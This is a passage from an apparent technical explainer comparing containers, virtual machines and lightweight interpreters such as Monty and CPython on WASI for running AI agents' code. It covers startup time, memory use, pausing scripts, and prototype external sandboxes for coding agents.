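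### Jobs that suit a container and jobs that do not

A container or virtual machine usually takes less time and work when a job needs software that already exists. Coding agents are the clearest case because they run shell commands and install packages, and Pydantic recommends a container or virtual machine for them. The same applies to data science with pandas or PyTorch, since waiting a second for a container is far easier than rebuilding those packages or doing without them.

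Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* lists problems with running many containers: handling sudden bursts of demand, restoring earlier sessions quickly, and giving agents access to services without trusting them with passwords. Cloudflare sells a solution to these problems, but Pigment independently ran into the problem of sudden bursts.

An interpreter like Monty takes less engineering work for short scripts that call a few tools and combine the results. The order report needs no packages, and with Monty the shop would have no image to maintain or price service to write. Monty also uses less memory, about 2 MB for an idle worker, so one machine can hold hundreds of sessions.

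Monty also takes up less space when a script has to wait for a person. According to Pydantic, a paused script needs a few kilobytes and a saved microVM needs hundreds of megabytes, while Docker's support for saving a running process is experimental.

CPython on WASI suits scripts that need most of the standard library but no C extensions, such as parsers for unusual file formats. Pyodide on a server is harder to justify because it takes almost three seconds to start and needs a carefully restricted JavaScript runtime around it.

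*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototype Linux sandboxes for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. One uses WebAssembly, one uses Apple's container software, and one uses a virtual machine. All three implement the same protocols, so a developer can switch sandboxes later without changing how the agent connects to them.
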